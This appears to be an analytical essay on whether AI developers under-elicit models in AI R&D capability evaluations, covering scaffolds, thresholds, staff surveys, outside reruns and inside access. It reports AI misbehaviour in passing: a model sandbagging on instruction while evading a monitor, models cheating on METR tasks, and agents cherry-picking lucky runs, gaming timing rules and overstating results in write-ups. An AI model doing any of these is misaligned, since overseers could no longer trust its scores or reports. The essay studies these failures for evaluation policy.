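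A fixed setup is also a poor basis for a rule-out claim, because such a claim is about what the model can do at its best. Developers can solve this by running the test twice, once with the standard scaffold for the chart and once with the best available scaffold for the decision. Anthropic did this with the kernel task. The second run is needed only where a model scores below the threshold and the company intends to rely on that result, which answers any objection that developers lack the resources to run every task twice.

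### How much error a safety margin can absorb

Developers also argue that their thresholds are cautious enough to allow for some under-elicitation. Anthropic set what it called a conservative threshold of 0.6 for its second research suite, low enough for it to be confident that a model scoring below it could not replace an entry-level researcher. A model scoring above it would need further evaluation.

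This approach makes sense, but a low score supports a rule-out claim only if it would stay below the threshold with better elicitation. If better elicitation could multiply a score s by at most g, then g × s must be below the threshold T. On the kernel task, T is 100×. If g is 2.25, the factor by which the experimental scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score, then s must be below about 44×. A model that scored 60× with the standard scaffold would look safe but could reach 135× with the experimental one.

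The necessary margin varies from test to test. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic found that telling Opus 4.6 to use its tools more, write its own tests and look for root causes only raised its score from 80.8% to 81.4%. On a subset of 45 harder problems from the same test, the model solved 21.24 on average and would have needed to solve about 6% more to reach the threshold of 22.5. The improved prompt might not have been enough, although a better scaffold might have been. Wrongly concluding that the model was below the threshold would have had little practical effect, because Anthropic had already taken the steps it required at that threshold.

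A margin can also be too small to rely on. Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124 on the second research suite, where the threshold was 0.6, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 0.604. A minor fault in the test could have put either model below the threshold. On the small-model training task, by contrast, Opus 4.6 achieved a 34× speedup against a threshold of 4×, so even the hardware fault that Anthropic later found in this test could hardly have changed the conclusion.

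Readers can make these calculations for Anthropic because it published its thresholds, but doing so for OpenAI is difficult. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI writes that this was below its indicative threshold for "High" self-improvement ability, but doesn't give the threshold in the text. Astra would have needed one more bug to pass a threshold of 80% and seven more to pass one of 95%. In the same card, OpenAI gives numerical thresholds for its biological tests and explains where they came from, such as a survey of experts.

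### Settings that companies may want to keep private

Some of the unpublished details are sensitive. OpenAI's debugging test uses real bugs from its own experiments, and its kernel test runs on its own chips, so competitors could learn about those experiments and chips from full descriptions. OpenAI also withholds details of its hacking tests, such as the names of the products Astra broke into, because some systems may still be vulnerable.

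That reason does not apply to most of the gaps in the table. Neither company cites confidentiality when it describes its AI R&D tests, and it is hard to see how a rival could use the time limit on a nanoGPT run. OpenAI published the five-hour limit on its post-training test and the number of subagents in its browser test. The threshold on the debugging test would be no more useful to a rival than either of those figures, and outsiders would learn a good deal more about the decision from it.

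### When the tests are most of the evidence

The most important defense is that no company decides based on one score. But OpenAI's published case on self-improvement relies heavily on its tests. The self-improvement section of the GPT-6 Astra card consists of the five evaluations, and OpenAI concludes that Astra does not reach the High threshold. The company may well have had other evidence, but it doesn't present any there.

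OpenAI also describes its capability evaluations, in every area it tests, as a lower bound. It warns that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out abilities it didn't see. This caveat is honest, but it means the results alone can't show that Astra falls short of High. OpenAI also needs a reason to think Astra's true capability isn't much higher than what it measured, and its statement that it tried "a variety" of methods is a weak one.

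OpenAI offered somewhat more evidence for GPT-5.6. METR tested the model on software tasks and found so much cheating that it did not trust its own measurement. According to OpenAI's summary, METR then considered other test results and incident reports that OpenAI had shared, and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI R&D. This is a good example of how evaluators can still reach a judgment when a test fails. But full automation is OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, and METR's judgment, as OpenAI summarizes it, does not establish whether GPT-5.6 had reached the lower "High" threshold.

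OpenAI dropped an earlier question set, OPQA, after a review found that some of its problems could not be solved under the test conditions, so any model would have scored too low on them. OpenAI found the fault itself, but only after it had used the test.

Sandbagging is harder to find. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, the model could do so without revealing it in its reasoning. The first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system caught almost none of the cases on a set of multiple-choice questions and fewer than half on a coding test. When the researchers told the model to evade detection, the monitor caught only 2.1% on the coding test. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. It has not found Astra sandbagging unprompted, and in other tests the model respected limits better than its predecessor did. Still, a clean monitoring record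 does not give OpenAI strong evidence that a low score is genuine.

In November 2026, about eleven weeks after the Astra card, OpenAI judged that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did meet the High threshold. It was the first model with that rating that the company had released externally. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited OpenAI for admitting this but doubted that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most. In a smaller change, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the evaluations used to assess the High threshold in a separate section from those included only for information, so outsiders can see which tests they ought to worry about.

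Under-elicitation remains a concern for GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI rated below High, and for any claim that a model is below Critical.

### Anthropic's move away from task scores

Anthropic's tests became too easy, so it had to find other evidence. When it assessed Opus 4.6, it needed to determine whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The model passed most of the thresholds in the first test suite and narrowly passed the one in the second. Anthropic wrote that most of its automated evaluations no longer helped to rule out that ability, and that it relied mainly on a survey of its staff and their impressions of the model on long, complex tasks.

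The card isn't entirely consistent about whether Anthropic relies on automated evaluations. Anthropic calls the tests in the first suite "load-bearing," but writes elsewhere that it does not use automated evaluations to rule out the threshold. The first statement may be left over from an earlier report. The inconsistency is small, but readers need to know which tests the company relied on to judge how much under-elicitation matters.

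At Anthropic, one team ran the tests and wrote a report, another reviewed and criticized it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy made the decision. The company admits a weakness in this process, which is that staff under time pressure used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the evaluation software and analyze the results. Anthropic saw no significant risk in this case because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model, but it warned that teams in a hurry may accept code they don't fully understand.

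The company also took precautions that did not depend on the rule-out. It called this rule-out more tenuous than any before it and expected that models would probably cross the threshold soon, so it prepared a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. Its policy would have required that report only if the model had crossed the threshold. The model already had the level of security that the policy required.

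Taking the precautions regardless of the test results is the best answer to under-elicitation in either company's published case, because it then matters much less whether the test was strong enough. This works well when the precaution is a report. It would be far more expensive if the precaution were to halt development, as at OpenAI's Critical threshold, and a company in that position would again have to rely on its tests.

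Later evidence has also led Anthropic to raise a risk estimate. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company changed its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low." It did so because it was less certain after companies disclosed incidents involving models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations, not because of a score on a research task. The change makes the use of wider evidence more convincing, since it shows that such evidence can count against the company.

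### Asking staff what a better scaffold could do

The survey about Opus 4.6 went to 16 members of Anthropic's technical staff. The main question was whether three months of improvements to the model's scaffold and tools could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Respondents were to answer yes if they thought this was more than 50% likely.

Answering this question requires a judgment about elicitation. A test measures what a model did with one scaffold on one occasion, and evaluators then have to guess how much more it could do. In the survey, Anthropic asks for that guess directly from people who know the company's tools and an entry-level researcher's work. Several of them thought that Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for the job but that its tools, scaffold and grasp of context held it back. Anthropic could not have learned this from a score on a fixed set of tasks.

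Eleven of the 16 said a replacement was unlikely within three months, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Some of the last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this view, such as saying that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and found that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported the result as none out of 16.

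The follow-up was reasonable, but Anthropic seems to have done it only with the people who said yes. It doesn't mention any such conversation with the eleven who said no. Some of them may have had too high a threshold in mind, or might have changed their answer if someone had told them about the 427×. When a company questions only the answers that would trigger precautions, the count of yes answers can only fall. It would be fairer to clarify the question with everyone, or with a random selection from both groups.

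Sixteen respondents is also a small number. Even if they had been a random sample, zero positive answers would be compatible with about 17% of the staff believing that a replacement was possible. Anthropic had no fixed threshold for the survey. It expected a model with the ability in question to get many positive answers from most or all parts of the company, which leaves plenty of room for judgment.

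The choice of respondents also affects the results. Anthropic's earlier surveys concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, but this time it deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic explains that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model can't have an informed opinion of it. Respondents' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity were lower than in the earlier surveys, possibly because the sample changed. The estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, so respondents either had very different experiences or meant different things by productivity.

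Anthropic later asked 18 people a similar question about Claude Mythos Preview, and four said yes. That was a smaller share than for Opus 4.6, a weaker model, where five out of 16 had initially said yes. With so few people in each survey, the difference probably depends more on who answered than on the models.

Respondents also have to forecast the effect of something nobody has tried. An engineer who has used only the standard tools may not guess that a new scaffold could more than double a kernel speedup. If staff have seen the model only in its usual setup, a survey can therefore miss the same capabilities as the tests. Respondents also work for the company whose precautions depend on their answers, which might lead some to play down what the model can do, although others may overrate their own product.

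Anthropic could partly address this by having a team improve the scaffold for the three months, test the model on entry-level work, and compare the result with the forecasts. Even a few weeks of work on the weaknesses the respondents named, such as losing track of large codebases, would help show whether those weaknesses were holding the model back.

### Measuring how much faster the work goes

Anthropic's other new source of evidence is the speed of its own research. For Opus 4.6, it took what it called preliminary steps, studying how its staff used Claude Code, its coding agent, and how productive they were. It found a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. By the time of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic was basing its assessment on whether the model could substitute for its researchers and how much AI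 was measurably speeding up progress.

This kind of measurement avoids many of the problems of a test. The staff choose their own scaffolds, give the model as much time as a project warrants, and try again when it fails. Nobody has to decide whether one H100 for five hours is a realistic compute budget. It is also harder for a model to sandbag on a year of ordinary work than on a handful of tests.

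But measured acceleration reflects only what people have done so far. A model that came out a month ago may have abilities that its users haven't discovered, and the tools needed to bring them out may not exist yet. If Anthropic had measured the effect of Opus 4.6 on kernel work before anyone built the experimental scaffold, the result would have reflected the weaker setup. The survey at least covers the next three months.

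Research speed is also difficult to infer from individual productivity. Suppose that half the time needed for a result is spent writing code and the other half waiting for experiments to run. A model that doubles coding speed cuts the total time by a quarter, making research only about 1.33 times as fast. A very capable model could therefore produce only a modest overall speedup if computing power limits the research. To separate the model's ability from the bottleneck, an outsider would need developers to report the gain in individual productivity, the overall speedup, and the share of time spent on each kind of work.

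Outsiders can check very little of this. They can rerun the nanoGPT speedrun with the same model and a better scaffold, but they can't rerun a company's year of research or interview its engineers without permission. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic did not publish the number of failed tasks, describe any of them, or state how hard the staff had tried before giving up. A hurried prompt or a missing tool can cause failures in everyday use as easily as a limit of the model can, so this evidence needs the same elicitation details that the test scores lacked.

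## The view that outsiders should run the same model again

Anyone who can pay for access to a released model can test it with a better scaffold, more time and more GPUs than the developer used, without the developer's cooperation. If the model does far better than its system card results, the developer's test was probably too weak.

An outsider can refute a rule-out claim by finding just one setup in which the model reaches the threshold. Outsiders also have more time to look, because they can keep trying new scaffolds for as long as the model is available, while the company's evaluation team works to a release date. The risk of an embarrassing result a month after release also gives developers a reason to test properly beforehand.

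Outsiders will usually get less out of a model than the company's own researchers could. This makes their low scores hard to interpret, but not their high ones. If a small group with rented GPUs beats the developer's result on the same task, the developer's staff could presumably do at least as well.

### What open weights add

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Besides changing the scaffold, outsiders can then train the model further on the kind of task in question, remove its tendency to refuse, and keep a copy that nobody can withdraw.

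*RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* describes an independent project of this kind. The project used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, to edit a script that trains a language model. The agent proposed a change, a remote machine ran the experiment, and the result determined how the agent's own weights changed. An evaluator could use the same method to test whether a model that fails a research task could learn to do it with a little training.

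Another method, TTT-Discover, trains a model while it works on a problem. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that TTT-Discover improved a GPU kernel used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, by more than 15% over the best human versions. The engineers who set the task called the result "legit." A test that only prompted the same model might have missed this ability.

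Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private, so outsiders can't apply these methods freely to the models in the system cards discussed above. When outsiders run those models, they can mostly just try a different scaffold, a longer time limit, or more experiment compute.

### What a week on the speedrun added to a day

Prime Intellect, which sells computing power and training services, believes its 153 runs of the nanoGPT speedrun were the first public experiment of their kind at that scale. Most of the models from large developers ran in those companies' own coding agents, such as Claude Code or Codex.

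The starting script took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600, a gap of 690 steps, so an agent that gets down to n steps has closed (3,290 − n) / 690 of the gap. The following table shows this fraction for the eight best runs, calculated from the step counts in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model and scaffold | Length of run | Steps after 24 hours | Steps at the end | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed at the end |
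|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 8.7 days | 3,010 | 2,726 | 41% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 2.9 days | 3,045 | 2,920 | 36% | 54% |
| Kimi K3, Prime Agent | 3.6 days | 3,125 | 2,930 | 24% | 52% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 5.1 days | 3,135 | 2,974 | 22% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 3.0 days | 3,180 | 3,018 | 16% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 6.1 days | 3,160 | 3,042 | 19% | 36% |
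| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, Codex | 3.4 days | 3,100 | 3,058 | 28% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 2.0 days | 3,120 | 3,105 | 25% | 27% |

The last two columns compare each run with itself, so the model, scaffold, task and hardware are the same and the main difference is time. A one-day limit would have hidden about half of what Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol eventually achieved, and more than half of what Opus 4.8 did. It would also have changed the ranking. Opus 4.8 was tenth after a day and fifth at the end, while Sonnet 5 fell from fourth to eighth, although its run lasted only two days.

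The extra days helped because the better agents went back over their earlier work. A change that fails with one training recipe may help with another, but weaker models tended to abandon an idea after a single bad run or a bug they had introduced themselves. Opus 5 returned to a setting it had already tuned, tried it with a newer recipe, and set a new record. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that hurt results separately but improved them together. One late retest accounted for 31 steps, or about 4% of the whole gap. An agent with less than a day has little time for such retesting.

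However, more time did not lead to fundamentally new methods. Prime Intellect found none in any run and could not tell whether the models lacked the ability to invent them or the speedrun discouraged it. Most of the models found similar ideas but differed in how carefully they tested them. The human record is also slightly uncertain, because it was still a pending claim in the public contest. Prime Intellect's statistical check had added 40 steps to the contest's figure for the starting script. If the same check added 40 steps to the record, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap.

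### Selected runs and a company's own scaffold

The table overstates what a typical run would achieve, because Prime Intellect usually continued only the best of three or more runs. Two such runs differed by 54 steps after a day. If that is the average difference and the results are roughly normally distributed, the best of three runs would be about 40 steps ahead of the average run. Those 40 steps are 6% of the gap, a small advantage for Fable 5 but a large one for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose selected run had gained only 130 steps in the first day.

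Choosing the best run is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do. But a developer that reports the average of its attempts will get a lower score, even if its test is just as strong.

Kimi K3 is the only model in the table that appears with two scaffolds. It closed 46% of the gap with Kimi Code, its developer's coding agent, and 52% with Prime Agent. The Prime Agent run took less time and used about a sixth as many tokens in total (112 million against 682 million). Prime Agent gives the model a Python session that stays open for the whole run, so it can build its own tools and keep them. Kimi K3 wrote functions that created variants of the training script, launched them and compared the results.

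Prime Agent is Prime Intellect's own product, so the company has an interest in this comparison. The scores don't prove much either way, because the two runs were 10 steps apart after 24 hours and 44 at the end, while two runs with the same scaffold differed by 54. The saving in tokens is more striking, but it also comes from one selected run with each scaffold. Prime Intellect would need several full runs with each to show that its scaffold is better.

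It did publish its harness and the records of its agents' work, including scratchpads, so others can look for mistakes. Outsiders can't check the developers' own research tests this way.

### Why the study doesn't show that the developers' tests were weak

Prime Intellect's figures aren't directly comparable with those in the system cards because the tasks and hardware differ. Prime Intellect used eight H200s, OpenAI a single H100, and Anthropic an ordinary processor. OpenAI also scores training time instead of steps, so we can't infer directly from GPT-5.6 Sol's 36% how well it should have done on OpenAI's test.

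An earlier experiment by the same company shows how much the conditions matter. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), published in May, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the optimizer speedrun for two weeks, and the agents carried out around 10,000 training runs in total. Both models beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and Opus 4.7 reached 2,930. In the August study, GPT-5.5 had only about a day, and its best run got no lower than 3,234. Prime Intellect also cut off the internet in August, partly because it suspected that agents in its earlier experiments had relied too heavily on other contestants' entries.

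A matched rerun would avoid this problem. The outsider first runs the same model on the same task at the developer's settings and checks that the score roughly matches the developer's, then gives the model a better scaffold or more time and measures the improvement. Without the first step, the result would be open to the same doubt as METR's higher RE-Bench score for Anthropic's model.

For OpenAI's nanoGPT test, the first step would take little compute. Ten one-day attempts on a single H100 would use 240 GPU-hours, about a seventh of what Fable 5's long run used. But OpenAI would need to publish the exact time limit, the scaffold, the starting script and the number of attempts. Outsiders can test a model without the developer's cooperation, but they need the developer's settings to show that its own test under-elicited the model.

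### METR's comparison of agents with paid researchers

In July 2026, METR published a study that plotted progress on the speedrun against money spent. METR wanted to know how much an agent could spend before a human researcher would have achieved more with the same budget. It calls this amount the agent's expenditure horizon.

The calculation needs an estimate of what it costs for a human to improve the script. METR interviewed two leading contestants and had a language model estimate how much work went into each past record. METR concluded that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this to $2,500. If a(x) is an agent's percentage improvement after spending x dollars, its expenditure horizon is the point at which a(x) = x / 2,500. Beyond that point, a human would have achieved more for the same money. An agent with a horizon of $3,300 has improved the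 script by about 1.3% when it reaches that horizon.

METR tested six models on the wall-clock version of the speedrun, starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. The agents could use up to 32 H100s at once, and METR spent up to $10,000 on each run over five days, counting GPUs and model calls. The harness prompted the agents to continue when they stopped early. For the newer models, each doubling of the budget brought roughly the same further gain, well into the thousands of dollars, so a test that stopped at a few hundred dollars would have missed much of the improvement.

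All six models seemed to make progress, but some of it was noise. Training times vary from run to run, so the best time so far will fall even if the script never gets faster. If an agent runs an unchanged script 100 times and the noise is normally distributed, the fastest run will be about 2.5 standard deviations faster than the average, and the agent may report it as an improvement.

METR therefore took every solution with claimed progress and ran it at least 40 more times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models still had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 at the top and GPT-5.5 at $2,300. Opus 4.8's final improvement was about 1.5% and GPT-5.5's about 1%. An outsider who had published the first results for GPT-5 or Opus 4.1 would have reported an ability that the models had not shown.

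The horizons are sensitive to the estimated price of human work. If a 1% improvement costs $10,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon rises from $3,300 to $14,400. If it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. The agents' own curves do not depend on this estimate, so they are more useful for judging elicitation.

METR thinks its harness was inefficient. Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, because the agents had constant access to so many GPUs and probably used them badly. METR expects a better harness to make the same gains more cheaply without raising the final result much. But nobody had built that harness, and Anthropic's kernel task shows that a new harness can also raise the maximum result.

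METR also proposes using the public contest to check its own work. Other teams enter records that their AI systems helped set, and if METR's agents do much worse, there may be a problem with METR's prompts or tools. Developers that test on nanoGPT could make the same comparison before publishing a low score.

### Expensive tests that revealed little

A bigger budget doesn't always reveal more ability. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new method for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a method recently published by human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

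On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and left out gains that broke the spirit of the task. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and picked the ones that scored well by chance, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

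On Epoch AI's task, Fable 5 had almost twice as many GPU-hours as in its best speedrun, where it closed 82% of the gap. The difference in results probably comes more from the task than from the budget. On the speedrun, it could try a small change, get a clear number, and try again, which it did 811 times. Epoch AI's task required an idea good enough to be worth tuning.

During Epoch AI's study, newer models came out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original. This suggests that the models also had trouble carrying out a research idea, and that a good hint in the prompt would not have fixed the low scores.

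Other expensive tests have had similar results. NanoGPT-Bench, from the AI research company Intology, gives agents about 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access. According to Prime Intellect, the agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress on the speedrun. That figure isn't comparable with Fable 5's 82%, because each group chose its own stretch of human progress, but it shows that several days on a full machine don't guarantee a high score.

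*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. They did all of the engineering without human help, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. The agents would have scored much higher on a benchmark that checked only whether the code ran.

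The research group Fulcrum had more success on a smaller problem, training an image classifier as fast as possible. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, it gave each model five runs of up to 100 million tokens. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the existing record, but Fable 5 beat it by starting training on smaller images. Its measured gain fell from 22.0% to 7.6% after Fulcrum removed the changes that only exploited the timing rules.

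These results give developers some support, since a developer's low score is more believable if an outside group spends thousands of dollars on a similar task and also scores low. The support is modest because Epoch AI tested only one innovation, and 3,000 GPU-hours is very little compared with what a large AI company can spend on a promising project. A flat capability curve would be better evidence than high spending, as it would show that the last part of the budget hadn't improved the score.

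### When the outsiders have the weaker scaffold

A developer sometimes knows its model better than outsiders do, though supporters of outside runs tend to assume that outsiders will try harder. For example, the official harness for ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can learn to play unfamiliar games, discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

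OpenAI changed the harness for GPT-5.6 Sol so that the model kept its reasoning and condensed old messages instead of losing them. Its ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Long research projects also depend on remembering what has already failed, although ARC-AGI-3 is not itself a research task. An outsider who uses one plain scaffold for every model could easily under-elicit some of them.

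Outsiders can reduce this risk by running each model in its developer's own coding agent as well as in a common scaffold, and by asking the developer how to set it up. Developers have good reason to answer, since their model may otherwise get an unfairly low public score, but the outside test then depends on their help.

### The cost of a serious attempt

Long research runs are expensive. Fable 5's run took 8.7 days on eight H200s, or about 1,670 GPU-hours. The best runs of all the models in Prime Intellect's table total about 53 days, or roughly 10,000 GPU-hours, excluding abandoned runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's run also used 2.9 billion tokens. The two-week experiment in May took about 14,000 H200-hours, and Prime Intellect could run it because it had idle machines.

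More realistic tasks would cost more. OpenRSI, an open research project that is building tests of AI research agents, lists sample tasks that need between about 5,800 and 20,900 H100-hours per run. Even the smallest would take more than three times as many GPU-hours as Fable 5's run, and three attempts at each of two settings would take about 35,000 H100-hours. Few university groups could pay for that each time a company released a model.

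The money would be best spent on rerunning tests that a developer uses to rule out a capability and that the model only narrowly fails, because modestly better elicitation could push the score past the published threshold and reverse the decision. Outsiders gain little by rerunning Anthropic's old research suite, which its newer models have largely saturated.

### Private tasks and restricted models

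Many of the most relevant tests are private, such as OpenAI's debugging test and the research projects in Anthropic's second suite. Outsiders can build similar tasks, but if the model does well on those, the developer can reply that its own tests were harder.

Public tasks have the opposite weakness, since models may have seen the answers. When METR started agents from an old speedrun record, Opus 4.7 recalled improvements that people made later. METR moved the starting point to March 2026 and asked the models about later records, and none knew them. The task will need another starting point as newer models learn about those records, and scores from different starting points are hard to compare.

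The model may also differ from the one the developer tested. Public versions come with safeguards that can block or weaken an answer, and they often hide the model's full reasoning, so someone with an ordinary account may not be able to tell whether a low score came from a safeguard or from the model. When METR (2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol before release, OpenAI gave it the final version, a version without safeguards, the raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex. In return, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and let OpenAI review and approve its summary.

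When a developer retires a closed model, outsiders also lose the chance to test it with a better scaffold, even if newer evidence suggests that the original test was weak. This problem doesn't arise with open weights. A developer of closed models could keep old versions available to a few outside evaluators with little disruption to its main service.

### Results that arrive after the decision

METR published its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Prime Intellect's speedrun results for the model followed in August, and Epoch AI's test in October, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. If Prime Intellect or Epoch AI had found a dangerous ability, people would already have been using the model for months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure, so the delays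 may grow.

A late result can still lead a company to add safeguards, or show it that its last tests were too weak before it reuses them on the next model. If the model's weights are open, though, the company can't undo the release, because anyone may already have a copy.

For AI R&D, even a test on release day could be too late. The risk begins when the company's researchers start using the model to build its successor, and they can do that for weeks or months before the public gets access. Outsiders with public accounts can't test the model during that time, however good their scaffold is, and some models may never be released.

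## The view that evaluators need access inside the company

To find out whether a company under-elicited its model, someone has to compare how the company tested the model with how its own researchers use it. Outsiders can see little of either, because the most relevant tasks, the best scaffolds, the logs of individual runs and the newest models are all private. People who favor inside access conclude that evaluators should work within the company, or at least read its records.

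Anthropic now makes part of this argument itself. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, and to report what they conclude.

The need for inside access is clearest with unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses one called Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On Anthropic's general index of ability, it was only about a month of progress ahead. Someone who knew only the general index would have underrated Model 2 as a researcher, and nobody outside the company could rerun either test.

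Staff also have far more computing power than outsiders. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public. That is a loose guess, but even if it is ten times too high, most outside reruns would use a tiny fraction of the compute of a serious internal project.

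### Three levels of access

In 2026 METR worked with OpenAI and Anthropic under three quite different arrangements.

| Assessment | What METR had | Company's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The final model, a version without safeguards, raw reasoning, a Codex setup guide and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to review and approve it |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | API access for ten business days, which METR used to run five tasks | Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the result |
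| Research speed at Anthropic, November | Internal data, interviews and a private risk report, over about 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

Most of what OpenAI supplied for GPT-5.6 Sol helps evaluators address a specific cause of low scores. Testing the version without safeguards shows whether refusals lowered the score. The raw reasoning may reveal whether the model decided to hold back, and the Codex guide should keep evaluators from lowering the score with a bad configuration. However, after the model's cheating made METR's own measurement unreliable, METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. If OpenAI had obtained those scores with a weak scaffold, METR's assessment would have contained the same error.

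For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. The tasks included a budget version of the nanoGPT speedrun and exercises in conceptual argument. Ten business days is long enough to try a model on such tasks, but leaves little time to respond to a disappointing result. In METR's July study, speedrun agents could work for up to five days. With runs that long, evaluators who had ten business days could run an agent, study its mistakes, improve the scaffold and try only once more.

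Anthropic then wrote in the Opus 5.5 system card that the model was far from substituting for its researchers, that its internal measures showed no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR had been more careful, calling its evaluation preliminary and saying that it was not meant to check compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Someone who read only the card's summary could easily overestimate how strongly the external testing supported Anthropic's conclusions.

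### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's study of research speed, went much deeper. The evaluators wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's work. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, figures on computing power and headcount, and forecasts for a future model.

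The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's best models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The true uncertainty is larger than this interval. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4.

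METR also considered evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 1), slightly below the twofold level in the Opus 5.5 card. If the overall pace had tripled, AI alone would have raised it to 2.6 times the old one.

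Access helped most where METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speedup of more than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

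In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. No outsider could have reached either view with much confidence from the public report.

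### What the assessment says about elicitation

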